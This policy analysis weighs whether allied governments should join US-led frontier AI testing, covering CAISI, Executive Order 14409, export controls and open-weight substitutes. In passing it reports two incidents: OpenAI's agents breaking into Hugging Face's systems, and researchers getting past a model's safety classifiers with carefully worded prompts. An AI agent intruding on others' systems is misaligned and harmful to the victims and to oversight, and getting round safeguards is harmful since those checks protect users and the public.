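# Incentives for Allied Governments to Join a US-Led Frontier Model Evaluation Regime

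## How the United States tests frontier models, and what joining could mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Most come from American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best can find and exploit flaws in software, and governments worry that they could also help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The US government therefore tests some frontier models before the public can use them. Allied governments in London, Paris, Ottawa and Tokyo rely on the same models and face the same risks. An ally could take part in the American testing, accept its results, align its own policies with it, or build its own testing body.

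Which of those choices makes sense depends first on what there is to join. The "US-led evaluation regime" is a set of American arrangements that developed separately, plus whatever role allied governments have obtained in them. No single organisation with members and a rulebook exists. The American arrangements are a Commerce Department centre's agreements with developers, an executive order of June 2026, an unpublished framework that officials wrote under that order, and an accord that six companies signed in September 2026.

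### Testing a model before release

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. To test hacking ability, for instance, evaluators might give the model software with a known flaw and record whether it finds the flaw and turns it into a working attack. They repeat this over many tasks and attempts, since a model may fail at one try and succeed at the next. They then compare the success rate with that of earlier models or human experts.

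Safeguards make it harder to measure what a model can do. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. If a safeguarded model declines to write an attack, the evaluator learns something about the safeguard but very little about whether the model could have written the attack. Safeguards also fail. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from the transatlantic think tank the German Marshall Fund, describes how researchers showed in June 2026 that carefully worded prompts could get past the classifiers on Anthropic's model Fable 5. Evaluators who want to know the worst a model could do therefore ask for a version with the safeguards weakened or switched off.

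All of this needs the developer's consent. Outsiders cannot buy access to an unreleased model, which sits on computers the developer controls, and only the developer can supply the version without safeguards. In July 2026, no federal law required developers to provide either. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, described mandatory evaluation before deployment as a proposal in bills in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

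The government can pressure developers to consent, though. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists the federal government's levers as procurement, research funding, classified deployments, export controls and access to critical infrastructure programmes. If federal contracts come to depend on taking part, leading developers may have little commercial choice. An allied government has some of these levers over an American company but not others, most importantly American export controls.

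The developer agrees to provide early access, meaning access to a model before its general release. A government may want early access for testing or for defensive work, which means using the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers get a similar tool. A cybersecurity agency can benefit considerably from early access without running any evaluations.

### CAISI and its agreements

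The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US government under voluntary agreements with developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The new name signalled a turn away from regulation, but CAISI's core work of testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons stayed much the same.

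NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements in August 2024. These memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson confirmed that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Meta is not among these five developers, although Tom's Hardware took them to be every major American frontier laboratory.

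Under these agreements, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use methods and threat information that they would not show to a company's ordinary staff.

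By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released. The total also includes evaluations done after release, and NIST gave no breakdown, so the number done before release could be much smaller than 40. NIST also did not name the models or report whether any result had changed or delayed a release. The count is decent evidence that CAISI evaluates models routinely, but it does not show how good the evaluations are.

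The testing arrangement also has little basis in law. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, and draft bills to change that had not passed. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements made no provision for public transparency about testing. Results go to the developer and to American officials, and an ally sees them only if either decides to share them.

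### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the defence of American computer systems, but Section 3 deals with testing. It gives three cabinet members 60 days to set up a review process: the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order lists NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only among the bodies to consult.

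The three departments must first develop a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tests that yields comparable scores, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark covers only cyber capability, a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI's own testing extends to biology and chemistry.

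The NSA director then decides whether a model crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to share assessments with anyone else.

The rest of the process is a voluntary framework that the departments must design with developers. A developer can use it to ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and non-disclosure.

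Those 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service describes this correctly, but many summaries say the period ends at public release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says only "before release", and Semafor's *View* says laboratories submit models 30 days before releasing them.

Two intervals separate government access from public release. Suppose a developer plans to let banks and power companies use a model from 1 October and the public from 15 November. Under the framework, the government could have the model from 1 September at the earliest. The order does not set the length of the second interval, six weeks in this example, so the developer chooses it. It might be only a few days, or the public release might never come. The German Marshall Fund notes that Anthropic shared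 its model Mythos 5 only with selected organisations and did not release it to the public. An ally on the list of trusted partners would get the model after the American government and before the public, but the length of its lead over the public would not be fixed in advance.

Trusted partners are organisations that the developer and the government jointly choose to receive a covered frontier model before general release. The stated aims of this selection are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not mention any foreign government, and the recipients of cyber tools listed in section 2 are all domestic: federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks. But section 3 does not rule out choosing a foreign ministry or cybersecurity agency, so officials and companies can decide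 case by case.

Section 3 ends with a provision that it may not be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. That limit applies only to Section 3, so the government keeps its powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

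According to the Congressional Research Service, the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. An outsider would need to read the framework to judge the last two.

### The framework nobody can read

Officials finished the framework on time, at the start of August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House briefed companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, on the framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). It then indicated that it would not publish the document. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) listed US allies among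 those left uncertain about the framework.

Most of what the public knows therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but that "state of the art" has no clear definition. People familiar with the matter told Politico, as relayed by Semafor, that the vetting would concentrate on top-tier products from American developers. If both accounts are right, a model from France's Mistral or Japan's Sakana AI would fall outside the review however capable it became.

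The exclusion of open models is the more awkward limit for an ally. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer's continuing consent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the best open-source models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily. A government whose hospitals and firms run open models would learn nothing about them from the framework. It might learn something from CAISI, which has evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek, so the gap need not extend to all American testing. The framework may also be extended to open models, which officials were considering a day after the briefing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

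Even the status of the arrangement is unclear. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), but Campus Technology found that the White House had announced no agreements and that no participant had publicly described a final one. Both accounts can be true if the companies agreed informally, and nothing public shows a signed commitment.

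There is a decent argument for some of the secrecy. A published test of offensive hacking would tell attackers what to aim for. Semafor's columnist added that the real use of the process is to give the American government a head start on what is coming, and that the government would want to keep that private anyway. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, counters that American export controls have for decades published plain thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators also called for a public framework and asked the administration for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

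De Mooy's argument is stronger, at least for allies. Washington can keep test questions secret and still publish its criteria for trusted partners, and a government cannot apply to join a list without knowing who qualifies. The Semafor columnist's defence should also worry allies more than it reassures them, because Washington's head start would be a head start over them too unless Washington shared it. Companies face a similar problem. In *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry told Semafor that firms which missed the briefing may stay out of the review because they know too little about it.

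### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It should have an internal team check whether the monitoring works, and hire an independent external auditor to check it again. An independent committee of its board should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

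The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. After meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026). The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

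Under the accord, a company examines itself and pays auditors to check its work, whereas under CAISI's agreements a government examines the model. The auditors' reports go to the company's board. Foreign governments have no right to see them, and the published terms don't give the US government that right either.

### Is there anything to join?

As of 4 December 2026, no known instrument would let an allied government join these arrangements as a member. Neither the order nor the published account of the accord contains a procedure for admitting one. The framework might address foreign partners, but it is unpublished. After the June export controls, the German Marshall Fund described the political architecture for transatlantic AI governance as "missing" and proposed a working group to start building it.

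The best-known proposals for a body that allies could join come from a working lunch between heads of government and heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June 2026. Reports from that week show that the executives proposed different things, although the German Marshall Fund says they "jointly" called for a US-led international coalition that would set binding rules and safety standards. The lunch was closed to the press, so the reports rely on company briefings, remarks that reporters confirmed afterwards and anonymous accounts.

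Dario Amodei of Anthropic told world leaders to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on a chip trade that excludes China, according to a CNBC source cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* (Sky News, 2026) reports that he asked for a US-led group of democracies that would control access to the technology and isolate common adversaries.

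Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" working closely with other democracies. Sky News adds that this technical body would have the support of the leading laboratories and could revise its standards every quarter. The Next Web names Hassabis as a co-proposer of the coalition, and he may well have favoured one, but his quoted words are about standards.

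Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate. He did not mention American leadership in the remarks that reporters quoted, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said afterwards that the United States would lead the process, as Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported. Sky News described Altman as rejecting Amodei's plan to control access. That is a fair reading of his statement that, once guardrails are in place, "we must err toward human liberty", although he did not name any rival plan in it.

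So all three companies gave American leadership some support, but the joint call and the binding rules seem to come from how the German Marshall Fund condensed the account. The Next Web reported that the lunch produced no binding commitments. Two weeks later, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged leaders to add enforcement to the companies' offer. It cited the Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body that can lead markets to shut out a non-compliant country. Brookings would have had little need to urge this if the executives had already proposed binding rules.

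The allied leaders were interested but noncommittal. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, according to CNBC's sources. Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7* reports, citing an OpenAI official, that Carney likened Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the financial crisis and he once chaired. President Emmanuel Macron of France made a more modest request, that governments first cooperate through their relevant agencies on security and cybersecurity. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

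Lehane told reporters that helping to create standards would be a pathway to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". For a government without a frontier developer of its own, the bargain is to help set the standards in exchange for keeping access to the models.

### Five forms of participation

There is no formal membership, so participation consists of five separate steps, and a government can take one without the others. The Netherlands could match American export controls without seeing a CAISI test result, and Britain can test a model with the Americans without giving the findings any force in British law.

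The least demanding way for an ally to join is to receive findings. An American agency publishes its results or shares them privately, and the ally uses them as it likes. Allies could read CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek, for example, without signing anything. Private findings on unreleased American models would be more valuable but would require a secrecy agreement.

Joint testing requires more of the ally, which has to supply its own evaluators. When NIST announced the 2024 agreements, the American institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. Governments that work this way can compare methods as well as results, so the weaker partner learns how to test.

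Early access lets an ally use the model itself before general release. American developers have given AISI this access, with an interruption while the Trump administration asked them to withhold unreleased models. The administration had dropped that request by October 2026, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). In early June, the European Union negotiated with Anthropic to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, use Mythos 5. Both cases depended on a company's consent, and Britain's also depended on the US government not objecting.

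An ally could also accept American test results in its own law, so that a developer with a satisfactory result would not have to repeat the test for the ally's regulator. An agreement between two jurisdictions to accept each other's test results or certificates is called mutual recognition. No such agreement for frontier models is publicly known. The closest equivalent is in the trade framework between the United States and the European Union, which commits them only to negotiate mutual recognition in cybersecurity. The secrecy of the August framework would be a serious obstacle to a similar agreement for frontier models, because a regulator would have to give legal effect to a test whose contents and pass mark it might not know.

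The last step is aligning export controls, the only step that need not involve testing. An export control is a legal restriction on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and an ally aligns by adopting restrictions that match the American ones. Governments already coordinate this way through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, such as sensors, lasers and avionics. The German Marshall Fund considers such bodies too slow for AI because they decide by consensus and take a long time to update their lists. It also argues that no credible control regime for frontier AI can work without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Washington is therefore the one making the request in this step, whereas in the other four an ally mostly asks for something that Americans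 hold.

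## Dependence on foreign models

The simplest reason for an ally to take part in American testing is that it depends on American models, but the degree of dependence varies widely. A tax office that would stop working without a particular model is much more dependent than an office whose staff use the same model to tidy up emails, even if both spend the same amount on it each month.

### Measuring dependence

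Four factors help distinguish such cases: how much depends on the model, what could replace it, how long switching would take, and who can cut off access.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish between a country's sensitivity and its vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much and how quickly a change abroad harms a country before it changes its own policies, and vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has adjusted. Suppose hospitals in two countries use the same American model to write up doctors' notes, and both countries lose access to it. One moves its hospitals to another model within two weeks, while the other has no suitable replacement and its doctors go back to typing. Both countries were equally sensitive, but only the one without a replacement was vulnerable. A government can estimate the initial disruption from how much work relies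 on a model, and the lasting harm from which replacements are available. The time needed to switch determines how long the initial disruption lasts.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how networks that businesses built for their own convenience give some states the power to cut off supply. Networks that carry money, data and goods tend to centre on a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can see everybody. It can also shut users out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

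A state with authority over the hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub this way. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies, when they agreed with each other, could use SWIFT, the service that carries payment instructions between banks, both to watch others and to exclude them. The United States could obtain information from internet companies without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for using those companies to cut other countries off.

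A hosted AI model fits this account fairly well because it runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, and every request passes through them. The directive of June 2026 also showed that export control law lets Washington exclude others from using AI models, a power that Farrell and Newman found it lacked over the internet.

The fit is imperfect because several American developers compete, and none is a hub like SWIFT. Competition protects customers against one company's decision, but much less against the US government, which has jurisdiction over all the developers. When Anthropic's models went offline in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available and was about as capable as Fable 5, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). But two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the preview of its next model, GPT-5.6,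 at the government's request.

### A bank and two ministries

The most familiar form of dependence is calling an American model over the internet, as a bank might do to screen payments for fraud. Suddenly losing the model would hurt the bank within hours. An engineer could probably connect a replacement in a day, but checking that it catches the same frauds and doesn't block honest customers could take months. The bank is therefore highly sensitive but only mildly vulnerable, and it can reduce its sensitivity by keeping a second model tested and ready.

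The developer and the US government can both cut the bank off, but they also have subtler options. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts a hosted model with a fighter aircraft, which stays largely unchanged after delivery. The provider of a hosted model can keep monitoring and reconfiguring it, and can limit what it does for particular customers. The bank might not notice for some time that it was getting a weaker version.

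A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids most of this dependence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a user can host such a model privately, send no data back to the developer, and build on a version that nobody else can change or withdraw. Neither of the powers that Farrell and Newman describe applies to that copy. The ministry still depends on foreign suppliers for its chips and for the next version of the model, since the developer may stop publishing weights. Those dependencies take effect slowly, because the ministry's existing copy would not immediately stop working if every foreign supplier cut it off.

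A ministry that uses no American model still depends on one if an attacker could use it to break into the ministry's systems. Its security then rests on other people's decisions about the model: how strong the safeguards are, who gets early access, and whether anyone warns the ministry about what the model can do. The four measures as they stand put this dependence at zero, so the measure of how much relies on a model must also count whatever relies on foreign decisions about it. With that correction, the ministry rates as badly exposed, with no supplier to switch away from. It needs information and a defensive tool about as strong as the model.

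Both defenders and attackers can use models that are not American. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The model took security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Even a ministry that knew everything about closed American models would still have to worry about attacks like these.

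### Open-weight models as substitutes

An ally's vulnerability depends largely on how good the open-weight alternatives are. Researchers usually express the gap between closed and open models as a lag, the number of months since a closed model first reached the best open model's current level.

| Published | Ability tested | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
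| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The rows in the table rest on different tests, so they can't be read as a trend. The best evidence of change over time comes from AISI. On its tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months, and the lag had narrowed to 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. Epoch's slightly longer figure in October came from a separate index and doesn't show that the gap widened again.

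AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model that did about as well, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On that task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and they have no active defenders. A government worried about real intrusions should probably still give the result some weight, since intrusions look more like a long chain of steps than a short puzzle.

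The current gap may be larger than these figures suggest. The closed models AISI matched against open ones came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI has seen, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, as The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, AISI thinks its setup slightly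 underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

A government that needs a substitute model for office work can tolerate a lag of this size. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's business grow. Such models are also cheap. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model that was clearly weaker at that task.

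Measuring the loss in months can understate it. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open models' average lag of four months corresponded to eight points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A ministry forced to use the best open model would have gone back roughly from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5, a loss most civil servants could tolerate.

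Cyber defence is the exception. AISI describes open models' lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models should fix their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A government that has only open models cannot prepare this way, because it gets the new abilities at the same time as attackers do. Late access also shortens the preparation time. AI Frontiers notes that the EU obtained access to Mythos about two months after a small group of American organisations did. If open models follow four to seven months behind, a two-month delay leaves an ally two to five months to prepare.

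The strongest open models in these tests were all Chinese, which makes them an awkward fallback for an American ally. Chicago Policy Review warns that a Europe which turned to Chinese AI would replace its dependence on the United States with a deeper dependence on China. The warning seems right for models that Chinese companies host and for plans that assume a steady supply of new versions. It is much weaker for weights that a ministry has already downloaded, since Beijing cannot recall them. The main problem with a downloaded copy is that it will age. The ministry would also have to test it carefully for hidden faults and bias, but it could do so without anyone's permission.

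### The argument for joining

Supporters can argue that the country should join because it relies on models built abroad, which it cannot inspect without foreign consent, and joining would let it inspect them.

AI Frontiers claims that leading American models, unlike American cloud services, are not yet deeply integrated into European public administration or critical infrastructure, and that other models are good enough for most current uses. It offers no figures, and a ministry may not know what its contractors use. If the claim is right, Europe would have low sensitivity today and some time to choose its suppliers well. But a ministry that an attacker could target would be no safer, because its exposure does not depend on how much its own staff use the models.

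Evaluators need an American company's permission only to test unreleased models and versions without safeguards, a small but important group. Anyone with an account can question a closed model after its public release, and nobody needed such permission to examine GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

Even there, consent must come first from the developer, and an ally can ask for it directly. The EU has done this with two companies. On 1 July 2026, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, a European Commission spokesman said that the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber and wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic about Mythos. About a month earlier, the EU had negotiated an agreement for its cybersecurity agency to use the model. Allies can therefore make direct deals with companies, but Washington can still interrupt them, which is the best reason to involve the US government as well.

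An ally that takes part in joint testing gets to inspect frontier models. One that only receives findings gets the results of someone else's inspection, and one that only aligns its export controls gets neither. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. Pax Silica is not a testing arrangement, so this is a loose comparison, but it suggests that cooperating with the US on one subject does not automatically help an ally on another.

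Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because inspection solves only some of the problems that dependence creates. The bank mainly fears losing access to its model, which a test report would not prevent. The ministry with the open-weight model can inspect it without American help. The argument works best for the ministry that uses no American model, because it lacks advance knowledge of what attackers will soon be able to do. A government could therefore have good reason to join American testing even if it had moved all its own work to other models, which is a little odd for an argument that starts from reliance.

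Participation may also deepen the reliance it was supposed to manage. A cybersecurity agency with early access to an American model will build its working methods around that model. Its staff will stop practising with alternatives, and switching will take longer every year. If the country's regulators come to accept American test results in place of their own, they may lose the ability to test models themselves.

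In the early 1970s, the bank now called Citibank was promoting its own messaging system, and European banks and its American competitors worried about becoming dependent on it. They built SWIFT as a cooperative headquartered near Brussels. About 500 firms used it in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions did by 2016. By then almost no bank could do without it, so governments could use it to collect information and to exclude countries. Farrell and Newman write that "focal points of cooperation have become sites of control." The banks had avoided dependence on a single American company, but the hub they created was far more useful to Washington.

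The SWIFT analogy is limited because banks rely on SWIFT's messages to arrange payments, so exclusion disrupts the payments too, whereas a country excluded from testing could still use the models. Some forms of participation also make an ally more independent. Evaluators trained in joint tests keep their skills if the cooperation ends, and they can apply them to Chinese or French models. Early access has a similarly lasting effect only if the ally uses it to repair systems.

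A defender of joining could reply that an ally will depend on American models whether or not it joins, so it should at least negotiate terms. Chicago Policy Review calls this "negotiated dependence" and argues that clear rules would reduce exposure to sudden political pressure. An ally would want to know what determines the level of capability it receives, when Washington may restrict access, and what protects it from abrupt withdrawal. The argument is good if the US offers terms that settle these questions. Otherwise, an ally would be sensible to prefer forms of participation that build skills, and to keep a substitute running in any service where suddenly losing an American model would do serious harm.

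### What the United States needs from its allies

American developers also depend on other countries for advanced chips, which no country can make alone. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Japanese firms supply other chipmaking equipment and specialised chemicals. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the fast memory that sits beside AI processors, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the processors themselves.

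In Farrell and Newman's terms, these companies are hubs that allied governments control. The Dutch position is the strongest, because ASML has no rival for its best machines and the Dutch government already requires licences to export them. South Korea's is weaker, since the American company Micron also makes the memory. Washington can both cut off access to hosted models and learn how they are used, whereas an allied government can refuse to ship machines but learns very little from them about what American laboratories are doing.

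A Dutch embargo on lithography machines would also take years to slow American AI seriously, whereas a provider can cut off access to a hosted model in an afternoon. Machines already installed would keep printing chips, and data centres would keep running on the chips they have. Much of the early damage would fall on chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which buy many of the machines. Meanwhile, Washington could retaliate quickly, for instance by withholding the American components in ASML's machines. Chicago Policy Review points out that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the harder Washington will try to reproduce its products at home. Threatening an embargo would give Washington another reason to speed up that effort.

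AI Frontiers is more hopeful. It argues that the United States cannot restrict its models for long while relying on allied components, talent and revenue, and it suggests that Europe supply computing power as well. Developers are short of it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for capacity. A data centre on allied soil would give its host some authority over a working part of the American AI industry, which the host could use much faster than an embargo on machines. But Europe would first have to build the data centres, despite high energy costs and slow planning procedures.

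For now, allies can more credibly threaten to withhold cooperation on export controls. The German Marshall Fund argues that American controls depend on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Those governments could ask for dependable access to models, or a place in testing them, in return for matching the restrictions. Withholding cooperation would hurt an ally far less than an embargo, and Washington has to keep asking for that cooperation because the lists of restricted goods need regular revision.

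The leverage is hard to use because it is divided among several governments with different interests. Farrell and Newman expect states that share control over hubs to need coordination before they can exploit them, and each chip supplier could do better by settling with Washington separately. Countries with no critical place in the chip supply chain would have to hope that the others bargained for them. There is little sign of joint bargaining so far. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, described a more cautious approach to Axios, in which governments join Pax Silica, work with the American ecosystem where they can, and "build around what we can't."

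## What early access and shared findings are worth

Whether a place in American testing is worth bargaining for depends on what kind of access comes with it. "Access" can mean testing an unreleased model to learn what it can do, using the model to find and repair flaws in the government's own systems, or learning what other people's tests found without using the model. A government can have any of these benefits without the others.

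A government might learn from testing that a model can break into a simulated company network, but this doesn't make the government's own networks safer. Repairing those networks does, but it teaches officials little about what the model could do in an attacker's hands. Findings from elsewhere cost the least, but they cover only what others chose to test.

Singapore has an agreement with Anthropic on technical exchanges about model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, but it gets no priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. By contrast, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, can use Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only for defence, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports.

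### What a club can keep for its members

A benefit gives a government a reason to join only if the government couldn't get it without joining. James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) analyzes goods of this kind, such as a swimming pool, that members share but can keep others from using. Each new member lowers the others' share of the cost but adds to the crowding. The club gains from another member as long as the saving is larger than the loss from crowding.

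Suppose a testing programme costs $12 million a year and its members split the bill equally. A third member cuts each share from $6 million to $4 million, which saves the original two $2 million each. A fourth saves the other three only $1 million each. The main downside of adding a member is the risk that a model or a secret finding could leak from it. If each existing member values that risk at $1.5 million, they should admit the third country and turn away the fourth.

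Instead of money, allies would more likely contribute evaluators, threat intelligence or repairs to widely used software. A country that can offer none of these is a poor candidate for membership, even if it badly needs the benefits.

Before a model's release, a club can limit testing almost entirely to its members, because the model sits on the developer's computers. Only members can use the unreleased model to look for flaws in their own systems, such as a tax system. The benefits of repair are harder to restrict, because governments also run a lot of software that others use. When a member finds a flaw in a common web server, the fix goes out to everybody.

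A government outside the regime also gets that fix, but it has to install it quickly, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Such figures vary greatly depending on how they are measured. But even if the true figure is much longer than 10 hours, a ministry that takes weeks to install updates gets little protection from someone else's early access.

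Whoever holds the findings decides whether to publish them. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Executive Order 14409 also directed the US Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and decide which patches to distribute first. A list of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be among the most useful findings an ally could receive. The text in the Federal Register gives no foreign government a place in the clearinghouse.

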